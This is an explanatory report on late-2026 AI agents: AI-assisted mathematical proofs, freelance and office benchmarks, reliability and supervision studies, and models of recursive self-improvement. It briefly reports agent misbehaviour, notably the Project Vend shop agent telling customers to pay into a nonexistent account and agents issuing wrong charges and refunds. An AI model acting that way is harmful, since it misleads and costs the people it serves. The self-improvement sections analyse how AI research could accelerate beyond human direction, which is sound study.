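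In September OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's agents constructed a vortex that shrinks and speeds up until its velocity becomes infinite. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* explains that a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem allows such a force, though Scientific American says this part of it is often ignored.

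About 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once, and they had a proof 88 hours after the first ones started. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's figure of roughly 130 billion tokens of output. At three quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 740 years to read it all. The proof is an extraordinary achievement, but it is weak evidence of efficiency in Chollet's sense. OpenAI also had a useful hint about where to look, because it began the effort after hearing rumours that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems.

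OpenAI released 722 more mathematical manuscripts in October (Understanding AI counts 706 significant results). On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes in complex numbers, each made up of two parts. The inputs for which the function returns zero determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from some trivial exceptions, the first part of each of these inputs is exactly one half.

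This was joint work between Alpöge and Claude. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler problem he understood, while Claude supplied key later steps. He admits that he isn't yet an expert in those parts. Meanwhile, Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft of a rival proof without AI, and mathematicians are still reading it.

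### What outsiders have checked

Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which software can check every logical step. A successful check establishes only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so someone still has to confirm that this statement is the actual problem. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its library Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof within a day. They ran several independent checkers. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT separately confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

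The position in early December was as follows.

| Result | Checks so far | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge with Claude | Outside specialists have certified the statement and the proof | People have yet to understand the argument fully |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force, OpenAI | OpenAI has published a paper and a Lean proof | Mathematicians are less confident in it than in the Riemann proof |
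| Navier–Stokes without a force, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster | No outside check reported | The authors had not released a numerical certificate that the proof needs |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Many have Lean proofs | OpenAI says the others could contain errors |

The comparison of confidence comes from the BBC, via Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*. The news about the second Navier–Stokes proof dates from the days after its release. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) says the institute's principles concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding, so the institute has not yet awarded either prize.

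The certified proof refutes the claim that LLMs can only repeat what they have read, because nobody had written a complete, accepted proof for Claude to repeat.

### Is mathematics a special case?

Sceptics reply that in mathematics, coding and games, software can check whether an attempt succeeded. This helps both in training, as with the coding agents that learn from passing tests, and when an agent searches for a solution. Suppose each attempt at a proof has one chance in 1,000 of being right. With 5,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%, and a checker will find it. Without a checker, somebody has to find the roughly five correct proofs among the 5,000 attempts. Repeated attempts help less in fields such as medicine, where a hospital can't test thousands of prescriptions on a patient to find one that works.

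The sceptics are right about this advantage, but it doesn't make the achievement trivial. A checker that rejects bad proofs of the Riemann hypothesis still can't supply a good one, and blind guessing would never produce 17 million correct lines. But the advantage makes it uncertain how far the ability carries over to other kinds of problems. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

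There is much less evidence from work that can't be checked automatically. Buckmaster told Scientific American that Lean had confirmed an earlier proof that he and Alpöge obtained with LLMs, but that the models' explanation in English was barely readable. Lean could not check that explanation. In a METR trial, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Neither case is a controlled comparison, and clearer writing may be easier to train than good research judgement. Still, both give employers a reason not to assume that an agent that can produce a certified proof can also write a sound report.

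## How much real work do agents complete without human help?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can do ordinary paid work by giving them 240 projects that clients have already paid people to do. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, who sold the researchers their briefs, input files and finished work. One project is an animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and another is a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. On average, the professionals spent 28.9 hours on a project and charged $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

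The agent receives the brief and the files and has to deliver finished work on its own. Three evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether the project counts as automated. It counts only if the agent's version satisfies the brief at least as well and a "reasonable client" would accept it. An agent that does 95% of the job gets no credit, just as a freelancer may not get paid for unfinished work.

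In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%, with some overlap. For example, agents produced eight seconds of video for a client who wanted eight minutes. The few successes included sound effects for a retro video game, logos and interactive charts.

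### A sixfold rise in under a year

Newer agents do much better, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

| Agent | Projects completed to the client's standard |
|---|---|
| Manus (best in October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
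| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Fable 5's score amounts to 38 of 240 projects, or about 15.8%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives a slightly higher 16.1%. The leaderboard has no scores for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the best agents available may do better.

Part of the rise comes from better conditions. The original agents had a budget of $30 per project. The three newest had $50, except Fable 5, which had $150 because its tokens cost more. All three also had up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. The published scores don't separate the effect of these changes from that of better models. This matters little to an employer, since anyone can use a better scaffold, but it matters for forecasts that treat the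 rise as progress in the models alone.

An agent that can complete a project may still not save the client money. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 budget on every project, each success would cost $150/0.158, or about $950, which is more than the average professional charged. The true cost is lower because many projects stay under the cap. A client who knew which jobs suited the agent could also avoid paying for most of the failures.

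Those jobs are hard to find because an agent's success rate on these projects doesn't fall as the time a person needs rises. The Center for AI Safety found that METR's time horizons fit this work badly because they depend on such a fall. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. So an agent with a 16-hour horizon in programming can't necessarily do 16 hours of an architect's work.

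The index also leaves out much remote work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, which probably makes the index easier than freelancing as a whole. They also excluded back-end programming (writing the code that runs on a company's servers) because their evaluators couldn't easily judge it. That may make the index harder, since programming is what agents do best. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect agents to become more useful in practice as their scores on the index rise, but warn that its tasks are too self-contained for a high score to show that agents can take over whole professions.

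### How the scoring rule changes the answer

Fable 5 also led a July test of 657 simulated office tasks by Artificial Analysis (2026), scoring 48.6%, three times its score on freelance projects. The two tests differ in both tasks and scoring. The office test measures the share of objectives that an agent meets without breaking a business rule, so an agent that updates a customer's record but omits the invoice can still get credit for the record. Opus 4.8 came within 0.1 points of Fable 5 on the office test, although Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many freelance projects.

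Scoring the same runs under two rules gives a cleaner comparison. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 professional tasks, reports the share of tasks each agent passes and a second score. The second score is much higher for every leading model, as one would expect if it credits partial work.

| Model | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
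| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% |

Opus 5.5 scores higher than Astra under one rule and lower under the other. Simple arithmetic can also explain a 30-point gap between the columns. If a job has ten requirements and an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each one, it meets 95% of the requirements on average but completes only 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, of its jobs.

OSWorld 2.0 tests agents that operate a computer through its screen. An early result of 20.6% counts only tasks completed in full, whereas a later 72.6% includes partial credit, so the 52-point difference combines any real improvement with the effect of the scoring change. The appropriate scoring rule depends on the job. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, promotes the model for tedious work such as filling in online forms and updating customer records. A half-updated record can be worse than an untouched one, so a buyer who wants an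 agent for this work needs the full-completion figure.

The measured completion rate also depends on the judge. To save money, the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 had delivered an attractive picture from an image generator that didn't match its crude 3D model. An evaluator could discover the mismatch by opening the 3D model in the right program, but operating such programs is among the tasks agents do worst. The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could help track which are improving, but a company could not use it to decide how much work to hand over.

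Even with a strict rule and a human judge, a test that gives each agent one attempt per task can't show whether an agent that succeeded would do so again. *APEX-Agents* (2026) gave agents one attempt at each task devised by investment bankers, consultants and lawyers. The best score in January was 24.0%, which newer models have probably beaten.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose an agent prepares a company's payroll correctly in 80% of attempts, and the company needs it to do so eight weeks running. If the attempts are independent, the chance is

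0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

or about one in six. The chance that at least one of the eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.2⁸, or 99.9997%. Someone who can recognise a good attempt and discard the others has an almost perfect tool, while someone who has to accept every attempt has a very bad one. To get through all eight weeks with a probability of 90%, the agent would have to succeed in 98.7% of attempts.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set out to measure this difference. They borrowed from aviation and nuclear engineering, where an average success rate is not enough to approve a system, and devised twelve measures of four properties:

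| Property | What the measures compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Results, sequences of actions and costs when the agent repeats the same task |
| Robustness | Success before and after rewording the request, changing data formats or making tools fail |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence and its actual success |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm follows |

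One measure of an agent's consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The value is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents that each succeed in 80% of attempts over a set of tasks can differ in consistency. If one always completes the same four tasks out of five and always fails the fifth, its consistency is 1. If the other has an 80% chance at every task, its consistency is only 0.36. An employer can give the first agent the four tasks it always gets right and do the fifth some other way, but has to check the second agent's work on every task.

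Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 general tasks that involve browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways and, in separate runs, gave tools a 20% chance of failing.

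Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much more than reliability. The overall reliability score improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Models often failed at tasks they had already solved. They handled broken tools well but could still fail when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. This fits the warning by Reid and colleagues that agents are sensitive to small changes in a prompt. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

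Results on predictability were mixed. Newer models were better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their average success rate. But calibration alone doesn't show a user which results to check. An agent that reports 80% confidence in every task and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence is the same for successes and failures. On the airline tasks, newer models were generally better at reporting higher confidence in successful attempts than in failed ones, but this was not true on the general tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

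The newest models also broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and serious violations were rare. Rabanser and colleagues were right to leave safety out of the overall score, because their safety score can hide rare but severe harm. It is 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its average severity, so an agent that caused the worst possible harm in one task out of 100 would score 0.99.

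The conclusion that reliability barely improved depends partly on how Rabanser and colleagues built the overall score. Most models already handled broken tools and changed formats well, so those measures had little room to rise. The score also penalises an agent for reaching the right answer by different routes, which matters to an auditor but not to somebody who only wants the answer. The 26 airline tasks are also a very small sample. The low consistency of results is the more important finding, because it doesn't depend on how the overall score was built. It also directly affects autonomy. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent which succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable without supervision.

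### How much supervision do people give?

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examines how much freedom people allow agents, which tests can't show. It uses records from the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and from other companies' agents that run on Anthropic's models. The median Claude Code run lasted about 45 seconds before the agent finished, asked something or was interrupted. The longest 0.1% of runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

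New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong, which is still supervision but takes less work.

Software engineering made up about half of the activity of agents on Anthropic's models, far more than any other field. About 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. These figures come from a company that sells agents and could see only part of what its customers did with them. Long runs don't prove ability, since an agent can spend 45 minutes on the wrong approach. Still, most people seem to have given agents freedom mainly where they could undo the results.

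For Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month in spring 2025. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

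A second phase used newer models, better tools and fixed procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop then mostly stopped making a loss, and Anthropic gave the procedures much of the credit. However, employees could still talk the agent into bad deals. One shop is only an anecdote, but its agent had to deal with customers who wanted things and kept asking, which most tests leave out. The agent also had no test suite to flag a discount as a mistake, and the loss appeared only when somebody added up the accounts.

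### Faster code, slower releases

The most impressive example of agents doing a large job comes from programming. Under the direction of one engineer, agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to another language, Rust, in 11 days. A team would normally take much longer to rewrite a large program by hand.

A port suits agents unusually well because the old program already does what the new one should do. Any difference in how the two behave is either the agent's mistake or a deliberate change. Nobody has to decide what the software is for or which features customers want. An engineer was also in charge of the job, so it is better evidence of how much work one person can direct than of what agents can do alone.

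The effect on software as a whole looks much smaller. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. At the highest estimate, coding activity per release has more than doubled.

An old engineering principle could explain much of this gap: speeding up one step of a process saves at most the time that step took. Suppose writing code takes a quarter of the time needed for a release, and the rest goes into deciding what to build, reviewing changes, testing and talking to customers. If agents wrote all the code instantly, each release would still take three quarters as long as before, so the team could release only a third more software. The real shares vary from team to team, and some of the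 extra activity may have produced code that nobody needed.

Review can even get slower as code gets easier to produce, because somebody has to read what the agents write. Zou and colleagues point out that evaluations of people working with agents often ignore the time people spend giving feedback. A company that counts lines of code will therefore see the added output from agents but may miss the time engineers spend checking it.

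### Which work runs with little supervision

Agents now do a good deal of programming with only occasional human attention, especially bug fixes, ports and simple web graphics. On the freelance projects, they also completed some sound editing, image creation and report writing to a professional standard. Most of this work is much easier to check than to do. For example, a program can run the tests on a bug fix, and a client can hear within seconds whether the drums have been removed from a vocal track.

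On the Remote Labor Index, evaluators needed 11 minutes on average to judge a project that had taken a professional 29 hours. They had the professional's version beside them, which a real client would not have, but even an hour-long check would take far less time than the work itself. The difference is smaller for reports, because checking a report's facts takes much longer than judging its style.

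The jobs that agents do with little supervision also tend to come with complete instructions and allow mistakes to be undone. A programmer can restore yesterday's code, and a client can reject a logo. It is harder for a shop to withdraw a discount it has promised, or for an airline to recover a refund it has sent to the wrong passenger. An employer can have the agent prepare refunds and a person approve them, but the time saved then depends on how quickly that person can spot a wrong one.

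## Could LLM agents build more capable successors?

Even if LLMs can't become superintelligent themselves, agents built on them might do the research that finds a better design. Much of that research is work they already do with little supervision, such as writing code and running experiments that a program can score.

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than people could design machines better than itself, and that an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow. People now call this process recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic says that no system can do this yet and that it isn't inevitable. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimates at least a 60% chance that it will be possible by the end of 2028. Jack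 Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he sees more of the evidence than most people but also has a stake in the outcome.

The argument rests on three premises. Agents must be able to do the research, including the parts that take judgement. Each improvement must speed up later research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. And research must not run short of anything the agents can't supply, such as chips for experiments.

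### When a feedback loop takes hold

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) turn these premises into an empirically testable condition. They start from algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when a new training method reaches the same ability with half the computing power. They then ask what happens if staff and computing power stay fixed and only the AI gets better.

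The answer depends on a number that I. J. Good's argument leaves out. Call it E, the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when A rises by 1%. If E stays constant, the pace is proportional to A^E, and each doubling of A takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the doubling before it. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months:

| Doubling | Months if E = 0.5 | Months if E = 1 | Months if E = 1.5 |
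|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 17 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| Fourth | 34 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 48 | 12 | 3 |

AI keeps improving when E is 0.5, but five doublings take more than 11 years, compared with less than three when E is 1.5. At 1.5, even an endless series of doublings would take only 41 months in total. No real system could do that, so E would have to fall at some point. Cunningham and colleagues call growth with E above 1 a self-sustaining acceleration.

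E is the sum of two effects. The first is the effect of past discoveries on the search for new ones, which is well below 1 in industries from farming to computer chips because researchers find the easy ideas first. The second is AI's contribution, which equals the effect of efficiency on AI's abilities multiplied by the effect of those abilities on the pace of research. If past discoveries contribute 0.4, AI has to contribute more than 0.6 for E to exceed 1.

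Good's conclusion therefore doesn't follow from his premise. Agents could do all the research and the loop could still slow down, if ideas get harder to find faster than agents get better at finding them. A dangerous speed-up also doesn't require full automation. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR points out that AI research could accelerate substantially before agents can do all of it.

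Money can strengthen the loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* adds an economic channel, in which better AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. AI companies already do this when they use their revenue to buy chips. This spending also makes the loop harder to detect, because if progress speeds up after a company doubles its spending, its agents may have contributed nothing to the speedup.

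### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort (people and computing power combined) each triple every year, so doubling the effort yields about one doubling of efficiency. Judging by past models, each doubling of efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. The loop can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points make research roughly twice as productive, a gain of about 15% per point.

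To see how close the companies are to a self-sustaining loop, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit then. Anthropic's staff have since said in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At 15% per point, the gain would have been about ninefold. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, but that it seems to be getting stronger and could soon cross the threshold.

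They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also casts doubt on it, partly because people use AI for low-value tasks that they would otherwise have skipped. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code as they used to. Kwa infers that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, provided the new code is as good as the old, though some colleagues at METR disagree. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only 4% per point.

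The threshold is just as uncertain as the gain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, rather than threefold, when every stage of development is included. Using that figure in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9% gain but above the 4% gain. But OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, each doubling of effort yields less progress and the threshold rises. The estimate identifies what companies need to measure, but it can't yet show whether their gains exceed the threshold.

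### Why the loop might run short

Chips are the most obvious shortage. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. An agent can write the code for 50 experiments in a day, but running them still requires chips. Better researchers may need fewer experiments to reach the same result, but nobody knows how many fewer, because the one attempt to estimate this from companies' spending was inconclusive.

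Some discoveries also help only with a lot of computing power. One study cited in the paper found that training methods improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models and only 1.5 for small ones. If that pattern is inherent to algorithms, a company with a fixed number of chips would soon run out of useful discoveries. But researchers may have found methods that suit huge models simply because they expected to have more chips every year.

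Agents may also speed up only part of the work, as they seem to do in software. If training has two equally expensive stages and agents can improve only one, the total cost can fall by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, which would look like an explosion from the outside for a few months.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest and picks the low-hanging fruit. METR has tested how much agents can contribute to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. The Decoder reports that METR gave six models a version that people had heavily optimised, with up to $10,000 each to spend, and the agents made only small contributions. People needed roughly 16 hours of work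 for each further 1% gain in speed, and most of that time went to ideas that failed.

The loop might instead work only for tasks that a program can score. Agents could then make training much cheaper and models much better at mathematics and coding, while progress in messier work stays slow. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. But they add that an agent optimizing only for benchmark scores might find a way to build models that learn from few examples and update their weights while in use. Current LLMs lack this ability to learn on the job, and agents wouldn't need it themselves to discover how to build models that have it.

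### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

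Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March. More than 90% of the work was rated AL3 or above, and none was rated AL5. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages.

This is a very fast rise, but the index measures who does the work, not how fast research advances. If the 26% of work that Claude leads accounted for 26% of research time, doing it instantly would speed up research by about a third. The effect could be smaller if the agents lead mainly the easy tasks, or larger if they also try ideas nobody would otherwise have had time for.

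In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says that by its own measurements it now has an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities, judge the results and decide what to scale up. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

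According to its data, by mid-August agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day that a person worked, and the median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices customers pay. Researchers ran more experiments than ever, although they also had more chips. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

OpenAI also tracked whether agents succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. This is consistent with the claim about an intern, since the definition includes human direction, but it means the definition is much easier to meet than the name suggests.

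These results also support Ramez Naam's argument that METR's chart overestimates what agents can do in real research. On METR's tasks, the best model had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours without help. On OpenAI's own research tasks, agents usually needed help with jobs a quarter to half that long. The comparison is loose, because the models and tasks differ and a researcher may step in to save time even when the agent would have recovered by itself.

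Both companies evaluate their own work, and both have reasons to impress investors as well as to warn the public. Even so, neither claims that its agents do research alone. Both describe a smaller group of people directing a large group of agents, and intelligence could keep growing this way without any system building its own successor. The feedback condition also applies to such a group, because it concerns how fast research speeds up, whoever does it. If research is limited mainly by human judgement, adding agents will help less and less.

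### Agents with a research question of their own

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents have that judgement by giving them the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to describe and control the personas that LLMs adopt. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables can detect that new data differ from its training data. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers hadn't been published yet. The researchers who wrote those two papers graded the results.

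Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and six days to write a paper worth publishing. The authors rejected both papers, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1.

The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, and needed help only with a bug in the scaffold. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and close to their own early attempts.

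The agents ran into trouble when those ideas failed. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent working on tables tried six ideas on weak tests, dropped them all within 14 hours, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such method would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

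Each agent could also consult an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the authors made later. Both agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again with a new approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reviewer that reliably recognises good research could provide the reward for reinforcement learning. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer recognises quality or just rejects everything.

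Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. The agent found more realistic data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, before properly testing its best idea, and again produced nothing new.

Two questions are a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. But they published the reviews and offered the material to other experts. The result is also more credible because the agents reported their failures and didn't invent successes. The experiment used neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Opus 5.5, however, so it can't show what the newest models would do.

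Agents have shown better judgement in other tests. Cunningham and colleagues cite one by Anthropic that compared the research decisions of Claude models with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Making a single good decision is easier than noticing after three days that a project is a dead end, but it is part of the same skill.

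The larger uncertainty is how much AI progress depends on this kind of research. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed score, such as the training speed of a small model. If better LLMs come mostly from thousands of such improvements, agents that can't write a good paper could still build more capable successors. If the next advance requires a new design, as Yann LeCun believes, the failures in these two projects matter much more.

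### What would settle it

The most informative measurement would be how much each gain in model ability speeds up research when staff and chips stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues call for a randomised trial to measure this. A company could give half of its research teams its newest model and the other half the previous one, with equal computing power, and compare how much each half improves training efficiency. The trial would have to count improvements that work in full-sized models, because teams can write more code and run more experiments without finding any.

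One good result wouldn't show that the loop could sustain itself, since a temporary speedup would produce the same result. The loop would be sustaining itself if the gain per point stayed above the threshold over several generations of models. But if the gain shrank as the agents used up the improvements that are easy to check, the loop would be weakening, even if agents did nearly all the work by then.

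No company has published such a trial. Anthropic's productivity figures come from surveys, and METR has recommended that it use larger samples and more detailed answers. Redwood Research expects that a credible measurement would change minds on both sides. Companies could also publish how much computing power their research agents use. Cunningham and colleagues need that number for their formula and could not find it.

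Outsiders can run a cheaper test by repeating the experiment on unpublished questions, which Kirgis and colleagues plan to do with newer models. If the researchers who judge the agents' papers began to accept them, judgement would no longer be the main obstacle, and the debate would shift to whether chips limit progress. If the rejections continued while the engineering improved, people would still have to choose the direction of research, which would limit how fast agents could build better successors.

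## What do experts expect, and how have earlier forecasts turned out?

Nobody has run a trial that would show whether agents can speed up AI research enough to keep the speed-up going, so people on both sides rely on expert opinion. Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, in which 76% of AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems.

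### The 76% figure

AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field. About two thirds worked mainly in universities, 19% did research for companies, and roughly a fifth were students. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76% of those surveyed thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

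Respondents chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% figure is based on roughly 150 to 260 people.

The question's wording is a bigger problem for anyone who cites the figure as evidence against LLM agents. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* (2025) replaced "current AI approaches" with "language models" in its headline, and many readers have done the same. The question was about scaling, so it tests only the boldest claim about the route to superintelligence, that scaling alone is enough. A researcher who expects success from an LLM combined with a lasting memory and a logic engine should also answer "unlikely".

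Many respondents probably think along those lines. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning are symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Nobody asked them how they would classify an LLM that writes programs and has software check its proofs. They also answered before any model had solved a game in ARC-AGI-3 or helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

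In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports. About 52% said that it does, 19% that current methods are enough, and 26% that they might be. Yet 66% said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, so at least 19 people must have given both this answer and the first. That makes sense if they expect the breakthrough soon. For superintelligence, the share who think a breakthrough is necessary rises to 69.6%, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. The sample is small, but it shows that researchers can think LLMs aren't enough for AGI without thinking AGI is far away.

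### Dates depend on the definition

Four other groups have published dated forecasts about AI. Since 2016, the research organisation AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario.

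| Forecast | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Condition | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues undisrupted | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | Science continues undisrupted | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI on sale outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
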